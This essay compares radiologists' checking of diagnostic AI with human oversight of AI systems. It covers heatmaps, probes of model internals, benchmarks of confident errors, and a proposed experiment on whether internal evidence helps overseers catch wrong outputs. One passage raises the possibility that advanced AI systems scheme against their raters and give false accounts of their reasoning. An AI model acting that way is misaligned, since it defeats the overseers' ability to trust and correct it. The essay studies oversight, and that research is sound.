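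The physicians had reason to rely on citations. In the table, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 decisions with a supportive citation (84%), compared with 50 of 75 without one (67%). They would have done better by trusting CORA more, since the published counts imply that it was right in about 87.5% of all decisions, five points above the physicians using it. An overseer who accepts too many wrong answers can therefore also lower overall accuracy by rejecting too many right ones.

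The researchers extend the argument to heatmaps, describing saliency overlays, retrieved sources and confidence scores as cues that may influence people whether or not the cues are valid.

### Where the analogy fails

The poor results for heatmaps don't show that all information about a model's internals will fail to help, because most heatmaps show only where in an image the model found its evidence. Better tools might identify what the model represented there, or estimate directly whether its answer was wrong. *Pando* gives some support for this view, since access to internals helped predict a model's decisions only when the tool isolated the features those decisions depended on. But better tools may not be enough, since in Jabbour and colleagues' study of deliberately biased models, clinicians' accuracy didn't recover even when the explanations exposed the bias.

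Software can also use internal evidence without showing it to anyone. Shi and colleagues used their probes to decide when to take a person's answer instead of the model's. On Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, none of the methods based on internals consistently beat the better of the person and the model. The result is disappointing for the probes, but the experiment covered only one model and didn't test whether people can use the same signals.

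A later CT scan or biopsy can often settle a disputed diagnosis, and hospitals can use the results to learn how often an AI misleads its radiologists. In AI oversight, there may be no such test for a novel research plan or a judgement about a model's motives. Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert labels to become harder to collect as models improve. Researchers can plant known flaws in models for an experiment, but people who catch those flaws may not catch ones that arise naturally.

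A classifier, such as a pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains, doesn't try to mislead anyone, but Jain and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems could learn to scheme and sabotage the people or systems rating them. That possibility makes the overseer's job harder than the radiologist's, but it is also the best argument for looking inside the model, because its own account of its reasons may be false. In *Pando*, when a model explained itself faithfully, asking it questions worked as well as any tool for examining its internals. Internal evidence is most valuable when a model's explanations are missing or misleading, and clinical heatmap studies have no close equivalent of that situation.

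**Auditing a model differs from checking a single answer.** The researchers who used heatmaps to find shortcuts in chest X-ray models had many images and time to run further experiments. An AI safety team deciding whether to release a model can work the same way. The clinical record is much more discouraging for a person who must approve or reject one output after looking at one display.

### What a human check can add

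If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, an overseer who corrects 12 of its 40 errors but spoils 3 right answers raises the total to 69. If a better model gets 90 right, and she corrects 3 of its 10 errors but spoils 5 right answers, the total falls to 88. To improve on the model's answers, she needs information the model lacks and has to recognise when to use it.

Radiologists still have an advantage over general-purpose models when confident errors are penalized. RadLE 2.0, a benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tested 16 models on 200 radiology cases in July 2026. Confident correct answers earned the most points, confident wrong answers lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best model, Claude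 Fable 5, scored 758.

On accuracy alone, the strongest models nearly matched the radiologists, but the radiologists scored higher under a rule that penalized confident errors. Suppose a confident answer earns 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Two readers could each be able to get 60 of 100 cases right. If one is confident about everything, she scores 600 − 400 = 200. If the other says "I don't know" on 30 of the 40 cases she would have got wrong, she scores 600 − 100 = 500. Much of the radiologists' remaining lead seems to come from knowing when they might be wrong, which is also what an overseer needs.

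Radiologists' lead over AI in accuracy has shrunk quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version of the benchmark in September 2025, and the best model scored only about 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that by November, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% on a later version, against 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists. The two versions aren't directly comparable, and both test general-purpose models, not software built to detect a single disease.

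In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven general models passed between 15.6% and 25.0% of 32 unusual cases that a surgical trainee should be able to handle. A human check could often help with such cases, but they are a poor guide to how often it would help with ordinary patients.

Shi and colleagues measured how much combining human and AI judgments could improve accuracy on AI safety tasks. They collected answers from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions, covering subjects such as deception and unsafe plans. Groups of three unaided raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so someone who always knew which answer to choose would have been right 78.0% of the time.

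Help from AI reduced this advantage. Raters who saw three possible answers from Sonnet with short reasons were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet had got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unaided raters. Their overall accuracy was almost the same (61.7% against 62.5%) because they did better where Sonnet was right. With a second method, which split each task into parts and used Gemini, raters were more accurate overall but again corrected fewer of the model's errors. Raters given either kind of help also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans in one set of tasks. The researchers didn't design these comparisons to establish cause, and the help consisted of answers and reasons rather than internals, but the pattern resembles the one in medicine.

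Combining the person's and the model's answers afterwards didn't recover much. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and type of help, the best rule for choosing between person and model averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found a gain of 0.4 points over AI alone.

### An experiment for AI oversight

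An experiment on evidence from a model's internals should give every overseer the same model outputs and randomly decide who also sees that evidence. One study in *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a similar design. Two groups could research GPT-4's long answers online, but only one also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. Researchers could replace that guidance with a probe's score or a list of active features.

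A test of whether internal evidence helps people catch a model's errors should use errors the model actually made, shown with the internal evidence from the same run. If researchers falsify an answer but keep the original evidence, the evidence may point to the correct answer, as the heatmaps in the Milan mammography experiment probably did. Another group could see shuffled evidence of the same length. If that group caught as many errors as the group with genuine evidence, the benefit would probably come from looking again or being more suspicious, rather than from what the evidence contained.

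The experiment also needs many wrong outputs. Suppose overseers reject 35% of wrong outputs without internal evidence and 45% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 370 independent decisions on wrong outputs in each group, and more in practice because several decisions by the same person aren't fully independent. If the model were wrong one time in ten, even 370 would require about 3,700 decisions per group. Researchers could save time by including a higher proportion of errors, but that would make people unusually suspicious. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people rely on it less later, so the order of the errors should vary.

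The results should then appear in two rows:

| | Output alone | Output with internal evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right | Share of outputs accepted | Share of outputs accepted |
| Model wrong | Share of outputs rejected | Share of outputs rejected |

Evidence from an AI's internals would be useful if it helped overseers catch more bad outputs without making them reject so many good ones that the benefit was cancelled. If it only helped them accept more good outputs, they would still miss as many bad ones as before.
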